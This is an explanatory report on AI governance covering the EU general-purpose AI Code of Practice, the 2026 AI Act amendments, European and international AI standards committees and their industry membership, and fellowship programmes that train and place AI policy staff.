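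Their protest did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The final Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over which ones they identify.

Company pressure may have contributed to this result. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft. The US government also sent a letter opposing the Code, but *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported it only at the end of April, too late to explain a draft from March.

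CDT suggests another cause, a narrow reading of the Act under which a systemic risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities. Help with biological weapons fits that reading much better than discrimination, which less capable models can also produce. The chairs could have reached this view without any lobbying. The reading also explains why loss of control stayed on the compulsory list, although companies had no obvious reason to want it there. The result suited groups worried about catastrophic risk much better than groups worried about fundamental rights, though the two had campaigned on the same side in 2023. Expertise probably mattered more here than in the negotiations over the Act, because experts drafted the text.

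### Signatures, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

More than 20 companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Mistral was still resisting the Act when it signed. That same month, it joined more than 45 business leaders in asking the EU for a two-year pause, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025).

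The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explains. Uuk wrote in July that the AI Office had more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

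Negotiations over amending the Act broke down for a time in spring 2026, mainly over industrial AI. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted lighter rules for it, and Siemens complained of double regulation. Benifei replied that moving industrial products out of the Act would split it into 12 separate compliance systems, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

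The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule six days later. The chapter on these models, which was missing from the 2021 proposal, became enforceable more than a year before the rules on high-risk uses at the centre of that proposal. Advocates may have helped to protect the chapter, but its opponents also had less reason to attack it by then. Most of the largest developers had signed the Code, and European manufacturers had more to gain from delaying rules that applied to their own products.

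## Technical standards bodies

The high-risk AI rules that the EU postponed in 2026 require companies to reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level. The AI Act doesn't define that level, and legislators left the details to standards committees. Illinois's audit law has a similar gap.

The standards these committees write can matter beyond the law that prompted them. A hospital can require the software it buys to comply with a standard. A court can compare a developer's conduct with a standard's recommendations when deciding whether the developer was careless.

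In the EU, some standards also have direct legal effect. The European Commission asks a recognised European organisation to write a harmonised standard to support a particular law. Officials then check the text against the law and, if they approve it, cite it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard, because then they don't have to prove that their own method is good enough.

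### Who takes part and who decides

NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI risk management framework in January 2023. Anyone could comment on the drafts, but NIST's staff decided what to change. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) lists the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following the framework makes someone responsible for risks, works out where its system could do harm, tests for that harm and decides what to do about it.

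ISO and the IEC write AI standards in SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up its counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021.

| | NIST's framework | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone can comment | Experts appointed by national bodies | The same, plus EU-recognised groups for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment |
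| Who decides | NIST's staff | National bodies vote | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides whether the standard has legal effect |
| Cost | Time to read drafts and write comments | Often a fee to the national body, plus travel and years of meetings | The same, though the EU funds the recognised groups |
| Agreement needed | None | Consensus among experts, then national ballots | Consensus among experts, then a public enquiry and normally a formal vote |

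Consensus in these committees means that no important interest keeps up serious opposition, so it does not require unanimity. The convenor, who chairs the working group, judges whether the group has reached it. If an expert objects once and then misses the next meeting, the group may settle the point without them.

These bodies also borrow wording from one another. DeFranco and Biersmith note that NIST's framework draws on an ISO/IEC document for its definitions of trustworthiness. By late 2023, CEN had adopted 35 per cent of its standards directly from ISO or IEC, and CENELEC 81 per cent. A definition agreed in SC 42 can therefore end up in both American guidance and European law.

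### The Berkeley profile

Outsiders can adapt NIST's framework to a particular technology or industry in documents called profiles. In 2023 Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published one for general-purpose AI. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds advice for developers of the most capable models to set limits on acceptable risk, consider catastrophic harms and use what they find to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

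The researchers did not need NIST's approval to publish their profile, so publication does not show that NIST accepted any of this advice. NIST's own generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers some of the same dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The overlap is weak evidence that the Berkeley team influenced NIST, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had requested NIST's document and drawn attention to those weapons. Distinctive wording that appeared first in the Berkeley profile and later in a NIST draft would be better evidence.

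A small team with few resources can still write a profile that offers companies and legislators detailed wording they can use immediately, though its use is voluntary.

### How Europe came to reject ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 had a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an anonymous expert, who sat on both committees, as saying that large American technology companies pushed for 42001 to serve as the European standard for this requirement.

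Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said that ISO 42001 applies to an organisation and its processes, while the Act applies to products. Experts also objected to the standard's focus on risk to the organisation, which would let a company weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profits.

Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in lawsuits if it does nothing. If the company considers only risks to itself, it could decide not to fix the system. The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so saving €1.5 million would not justify the harm.

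JTC 21's experts agreed to start a new project and go through 42001 line by line, keeping what suited the Act and departing from the rest. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission also examined 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act.

The replacement, EN 18286, went out for public enquiry after October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard to support the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission had rejected 42001 partly because of its concept of risk, so the standard it later approved presumably uses the Act's concept.

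The companies that wanted 42001 lost this argument even though a Microsoft employee had edited 42001 in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the topic. Experts made the case against it, but the Commission could refuse to cite any standard it considered unsuitable, which gave the companies a strong reason to compromise. The working group's minutes might show whether the experts had already won before the Commission gave its view, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish them.

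The expert on both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21 in connection with a law. Many of the same people sit on both committees. This suggests the legal setting changed what they were willing to dispute, and that better arguments alone would probably not have been enough.

### How many members come from companies

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership either, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added people whom others clearly described as members and a few from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143.

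| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives were European, and nearly a quarter worked for US corporations. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group.

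The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the true membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the count missed 57 people, and the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants may mention it to attract clients, and employees of large companies may need permission to do so.

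In that January 2025 reply, the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. In February 2026 it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. It cited a questionnaire within JTC 21, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

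Both statements could be true of the same committee if consultants described themselves as independent. Moving the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count out of the industry group lowers industry's share from 55 to 38 per cent. People from smaller organisations may also have joined the committee, or been more willing to answer the survey. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the categories.

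Consultants are a problem for any count because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them. A consultant who looks independent may work for a large developer or have only small clients. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could not settle the matter from its own records, since JTC 21's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC addressed transparency but not the number of company members. They cited JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as unusual efforts to inform the public.

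### Votes in the national committees

National standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21 and decide their positions in committees at home, so membership of JTC 21 itself matters less than it seems. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies made up more than half of the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society had 4 per cent of the French seats and two of the 89 British seats. The UK still takes part in European standards work after leaving the EU.

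A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A consumer group with one specialist cannot join several committees in this way. The four groups that the EU recognises as representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can join JTC 21's discussions but cannot vote.

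Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders have to present the position agreed in their own country, so the role doesn't give their employer that country's vote. It may still help the employer, because leaders usually have time to take an active part in forming that position.

### What the work rewards

An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow its AI work and that at most five write the standards. Someone who can turn a concern into a clause that other experts accept may therefore have far more influence than would be expected from the membership figures. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies can submit their internal policies, which become the starting point for everyone else.

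Editors control the working text between meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found that seven ISO/IEC standards on JTC 21's work list had a named editor, and that six of those editors represented companies. Convenors can also influence the outcome when they decide whether consensus exists.

Experience brings less visible advantages, and some participants have worked on standards for 20 years and know the procedure by heart. One JTC 21 expert described how a well-timed question could influence a discussion, and how someone could abstain in a way that led everyone else to object. These accounts come from interviews, most of them anonymous, so they can suggest which skills help but not how much they help.

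Small groups sometimes win important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on widening participation, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society representatives, who have an interest in believing their work was effective, told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had improved the protection of fundamental rights.

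Organisations with few staff struggle to keep up this work. One expert from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and the trade union representative said that handling members' comments and attending meetings was a full-time job. The EU gives its four recognised groups a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this covers all their work on standards, from machinery to chemicals.

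Work in SC 42 would add to these costs, and the four groups have no automatic right to join it. But more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so a group that waits for the European draft may be objecting to a definition that other experts agreed on years earlier.

Academics could supply some of the missing expertise, but universities seldom reward them for it. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, attribute civil society's small role to "opportunity costs" and long-established habits, and urge academics to take part much more. An AI network at Lund University, where they work, has supported membership of the Swedish AI standards committee, so any employee can get involved. This covers the fee, but researchers still need time for years of meetings that produce no publications.

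### The European standards at the end of 2026

The Commission wanted its AI standards in 2025. By late 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Only some of them can give companies legal protection, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

The draft on risk management, which will have to address acceptable risk, went to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A draft on cybersecurity went to enquiry the same month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027. Duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, so companies may have less than a year to adapt to some standards.

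CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025 to save time. If national bodies approve one of the delayed drafts at the enquiry stage, it can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A safety group that first sees a draft at the enquiry can still urge national bodies to reject it, but if they approve it, the group's comments will not change the first version. The new procedure therefore favours people who were in the working group from the start.

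Commission officials have become more involved in drafting. Seven follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They objected to the level of detail in the requirements, among other things. Advocates who cannot attend every meeting might do better to convince these officials, who can warn a working group that the Commission would refuse to cite its text.

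The process may become less secret. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about unpublished minutes and membership remained open (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission had argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. On 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

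The Commission had by then proposed wider reforms, including new transparency duties and stronger obligations to include civil society and academics. The reforms would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, a Brussels Times report. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the reforms.

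### Whether a standard can bind frontier developers

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems but not the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. Companies can use the Code of Practice for those risks. In the United States, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but it relies on industry to lead the work and cannot require developers to follow the resulting standards.

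Even with a suitable request, a committee would find some duties for frontier AI developers much easier to write than others. It could require a developer to test whether each model helps with biological weapons, keep records and name the person who approves the release. It would struggle to set a limit on how much help a model may give. Standards writers can limit how fast a toy burns because they can burn toys and measure the result, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI-enabled pandemics.

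Committees tend to deal with this difficulty by standardising processes, though Hallensleben admits that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gives the example of a company that takes every prescribed step against biased data and still sells a discriminatory system. A frontier developer could likewise complete every required test and still release a dangerous model, although a regulator could at least examine its records.

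European standards currently take six years on average. At that pace, one begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be ready in late 2028. The committee could write general requirements that stay valid as models change, but these would leave developers more room to interpret them. Detailed tests would be easier to enforce but would probably go out of date sooner.

The experts with the most practical knowledge of frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, so a voluntary standard is likely to stay close to what those companies already do. The expert who sat on both committees said that industry lobbying had often reduced ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The EU departed from ISO/IEC 42001 only when a law defined risk differently and the Commission could reject a text that ignored the definition. A standard can therefore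 include a duty to test or report if a law requires it and officials are prepared to reject a weak draft. Safety advocates who want a limit on acceptable catastrophic risk would do better to seek it from legislators first, and then send someone to the committee who can stay for several years.

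## Programmes that train and place advocates

Legislatures, agencies and standards committees need people who understand AI. Several nonprofits try to supply them by funding government jobs, running research fellowships or teaching courses. Most of these programmes train experts and officials rather than lobbyists, so their graduates become advocates only if they later choose to promote a particular policy.

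### Paid placements in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, saw the need in 2019 while hiring for a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that it was risky to hire people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and that there were very few programmes where he could send them to get it.

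Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants take part-time online training in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they apply to host organisations with Horizon's help. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, and the hosts direct the fellows' work.

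| Level | Usual experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months, in think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits, and some can renew for a second term. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want its pay to be high enough to attract people who would later refuse a government salary.

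The Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 85 current and former fellows in its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and more than 100 a year later. These rounded figures suggest that the programme adds tens of people a year, though they do not give the size of a cohort. TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists in congressional offices.

In April 2025 Horizon opened a part-time, online Career Accelerator. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes it as suited to mid-career professionals moving into AI policy, academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and policy staff new to AI. The second cohort had 45 participants. By early 2026 Horizon had approved 15 career grants and was offering up to $100,000 per participant, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Program Director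 (Career Accelerator)*.

In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service would not fund work with 501(c)(4) groups or any other lobbying or campaign work, so a participant could use a grant to move into a think tank but not to lobby for an audit bill.

### Research fellowships, courses and practice briefings

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the United States offer research fellowships. These teach people to gather evidence and defend a proposal, but give them less practice in persuading a committee chair to adopt it. Talos Network prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe and helps place them. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses, which can help people decide whether to work in the field.

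A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* complains that there is little good training beyond this entry level. The contributor names Horizon, Talos, the research programme MATS and ML4Good, which was about to turn its technical bootcamps into governance ones.

ML4Good's founder, who also runs a think tank, reports the programme's results in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026). ML4Good has held more than 20 bootcamps in ten countries. About 150 of its roughly 400 alumni, or 38 per cent, now work at places such as the EU AI Office, MATS and Britain's AI Security Institute. Horizon claims that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The difference is weak evidence about teaching quality, because Horizon's alumni have already held a policy job and many of ML4Good's came to learn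 technical skills.

Torchbearer Community trains people in ControlAI's method of briefing politicians. lgonza and a co-author plan to study this training to find out whether the method works for people outside ControlAI. So far, the best evidence that others can learn it comes from Canada, where one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. He assembled a cross-party group of signatories, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The method evidently does not depend on the London team, but ControlAI chose and paid Buteau for this work, so his results cannot show what a volunteer would learn from a course.

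### Which skills can be taught

Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, separates five attributes of policy entrepreneurs from seven skills. Universities and executive courses already teach the skills, he writes. He is less clear about the attributes. His diagram describes them as qualities people can nurture, but his text doubts that people can readily acquire them. If the text is right, a programme has to find applicants who already have them. Horizon's published process seems to combine teaching and selection:

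| Mintrom's list | Kind | Where it could enter Horizon's process |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinking | Skill | Training in how government works |
| Collecting evidence, making arguments | Skills | Training in memos and policy analysis; the work test |
| Engaging multiple audiences | Skill | Training in writing for policymakers |
| Networking | Skill | The Washington weekend and introductions to hosts |
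| Team building, negotiating | Skills | No mention in the outline of the training |
| Ambition, tenacity | Attributes | Written application and references |
| Social acuity, sociability | Attributes | Interviews with Horizon and with hosts |
| Credibility | Attribute | Partly the selection, partly the job itself |

Credibility is the attribute a placement can most obviously change. Mintrom thinks people can gain it from expertise, a position in government or a compelling life story. A year with a Senate committee gives them the position in government.

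The lack of any mention of negotiating is more worrying, because what happened to audit duties in California and Illinois depended on bargaining over clauses. Fellows may learn to negotiate from their hosts, but only if the hosts let them attend negotiations.

Few people have all 12 qualities, and Mintrom stresses that policy entrepreneurs work in teams. He cites Roberts and King's 1996 study of school choice in Minnesota, where people with ideas from grassroots groups worked closely with legislators who knew parliamentary procedure in detail. A training programme could copy this by pairing an AI researcher with an experienced legislative aide, instead of trying to teach each of them both jobs.

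### Three researchers for every advocate

The head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. *The current bottleneck is political will* repeats this estimate without a new count, so it is not independent evidence for the figure.

He took job titles from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers' time according to what their staff did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or train people. He did not publish the names because many people in the field prefer to keep a low profile, so the count is hard to check.

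He also excluded CAIP's own ten staff, who were likely to lose their jobs because most of the field's institutional funders had declined to fund it. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. CAIP's lack of funding also gave him a reason to believe that funders neglected advocacy, although this does not make his figures wrong.

Job titles are a rough guide to what people do. Anyone counting by title would probably have classed Dean Ball as a researcher while he was a fellow at Fathom, although he was also promoting his own policy design.

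CAIP's head argues that research changes nothing unless somebody takes it to people with power. One surveyor can help a thousand builders work efficiently, but a crew of two should not make one of them a full-time surveyor. He describes the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each of these grows in proportion to the number of people working on it, then:

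**value ∝ researchers × advocates**

Multiplying the current 202.5 researchers by 55.75 advocates gives about 11,300. Splitting the same 258 people equally would give about 16,700, or 48 per cent more. Three advocates for each researcher would give about 12,500, only 11 per cent more than now. This simple model supports moving towards equal numbers but not far beyond them.

The essay suggests one advocate for each researcher, or perhaps three. Three makes more sense if the field already has a stock of unused ideas, since old research remains available when a researcher changes jobs. CAIP's head listed 11 policies that he believed nobody had fully developed. For example, GovAI proposed in 2020 that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extreme profits, but to his knowledge nobody had written a clause that a company could add to its charter.

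The opposing view is that advocates without good research have little to offer once a politician agrees to help. The essay cites Richard Ngo's argument that raising awareness can backfire when advocates lack concrete proposals, because alarmed people may race to build AI themselves. It also cites Ball's worry that early action could lock in a bad approach. The author replies that advocates now have plenty of specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice.

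Events in 2023 and 2026 support part of each argument. After ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament could draw on existing definitions, while the US senators who negotiated in September 2026 had no agreed text. In both cases the useful work was turning an idea into wording that legislators could adopt, and counting researchers and advocates usually doesn't measure that work.

People can also learn things from this work that they would not find in a literature review. When CAIP showed its model bill to congressional offices, the offices often asked which department would run the new safety office. CAIP's staff learned from employees of NIST, the standards agency, that NIST did not want to host enforcement. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office.

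### Who pays the fellows

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, incubated Horizon's fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Critics see a conflict of interest in a funder with strong views on AI paying people who work in the offices that write AI rules. A fellow may summarise a bill for a senator or suggest which experts to call. Some AI experts also told journalists that Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on long-term risks and too little on current harms.

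When The Chronicle of Philanthropy put this concern to Zwetsloot, he said he had run the project independently from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, he said former employees can be quite critical of those companies.

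Horizon has also found other funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for other donors. The filings do not show who recommended those grants, so we cannot tell from them how far Horizon has reduced its dependence on people with similar views.

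Zwetsloot gives a good answer to the charge that donors instruct fellows, but a donor does not need to instruct people who already share its priorities. The hosts provide some protection because they interview fellows and supervise their work. Fellows have also gone to places as different as the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Carnegie Endowment. Horizon could test for bias by asking outside reviewers to compare memos by fellows and other staff without knowing who wrote them.

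People in AI governance disagree about how open they should be. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue published by habryka, discusses how much sympathy to have for people who keep some of their motives and affiliations private. CAIP's head thinks keeping a low profile is a mistake, because politicians who see through it will have no reason to trust the person. If he is right, fellows have a lot to lose, since their advantage over lobbyists may depend on colleagues seeing them as neutral, as an experiment with veterans' bills tentatively suggested.

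### Placement rates and near-miss applicants

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, reports a placement rate of 100 per cent and says that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but the evaluator still considered it too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. Horizon's 2026 notice gives slightly lower figures, with nearly 100 per cent matched to a host and over 90 per cent of alumni moving into full-time policy or government jobs.

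These rates would be high even if the fellowship had changed few careers. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon has to choose applicants who would accept government pay in the long term. Suppose 92 of 100 alumni work in policy. If 80 of them would have found policy jobs without Horizon, the fellowship added 12 people to the field. If only 30 would have, it added 62, though the placement rate is 92 per cent in both cases.

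A fairer test would compare fellows who narrowly won a place with applicants who narrowly missed one. Horizon could rank applicants by score, follow 40 people on each side of the cut-off, and check three years later who had a full-time policy job. A lottery among borderline applicants for the last few places would be better still, because interviewers may favour qualities that the scores leave out.

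Even this test could detect only a very large effect. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly:

**difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here *n* is the number of people in each group and *p* is the average share with policy jobs across the two groups. If 30 per cent of near-miss applicants and 60 per cent of fellows get such jobs, *p* is 0.45, and with 40 people in each group the formula gives 0.31. The fellowship would therefore have to raise the share by about 30 percentage points, roughly doubling it, for the study to reliably detect its effect.

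If the true effect were 15 points, a study of this size would have slightly more than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Horizon would need about 160 people in each group, but it had only about a hundred fellows and alumni in 2026. It could pool its data with TechCongress and other placement programmes, or wait several years. Including applicants further from the cut-off would enlarge the groups sooner but make them less alike.

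Rejected applicants may join the Career Accelerator or another fellowship, and the study would then measure Horizon's advantage over their next-best option. Some fellows may also take posts that other capable people would have filled, but other posts might have stayed empty. One early fellow helped run the federal government's free COVID test and mask programme from a new office that, according to Zwetsloot, might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

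### How people who wrote AI laws got there

Another way to judge these programmes is to start with the laws and ask how the people who worked on them got into that work.

| Person | Part in the rules | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriele Mazzini | Main drafter of the EU AI Act in the Commission | Commission official |
| Laura Caroli | Lead technical negotiator on the Act for Brando Benifei | European Parliament staff |
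| Kai Zenner | Negotiated technical details of the Act for Axel Voss | European Parliament staff |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice | AI researcher |
| Scott Wiener | Author of California's SB 53 | State senator |
| Daniel Didech | Proposed audits in Illinois and sponsored SB 315 in the House | State representative |
| Scott Wisor | Helped to shape SB 315 | Policy director of the Secure AI Project |

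Five of the seven held government posts, and none was on a training fellowship at the time, although some may have completed one earlier. This is weak evidence against the programmes, partly because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before Horizon's first class. Junior staff also seldom get public credit for a clause, so a fellow could have drafted part of one of these laws without appearing in the table. The table also omits people with similar careers who worked on bills that failed.

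The careers suggest that placements put people closer to the drafting than research fellowships do. Caroli and Zenner could work on compromises because members of the European Parliament employed them, while outside researchers had to persuade someone involved in the negotiations. A programme would struggle to reproduce Bengio's route, since he was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

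How long a fellow stays in a job may matter as much as getting one. The EU took about three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, and two years passed between Wiener's outline of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. A fellow who leaves after 12 months would probably miss the final negotiations over such a law. Programmes would give funders better evidence if they published which bills and standards their alumni had worked on, what they had contributed, and whether they were still in the job when the final text was agreed.
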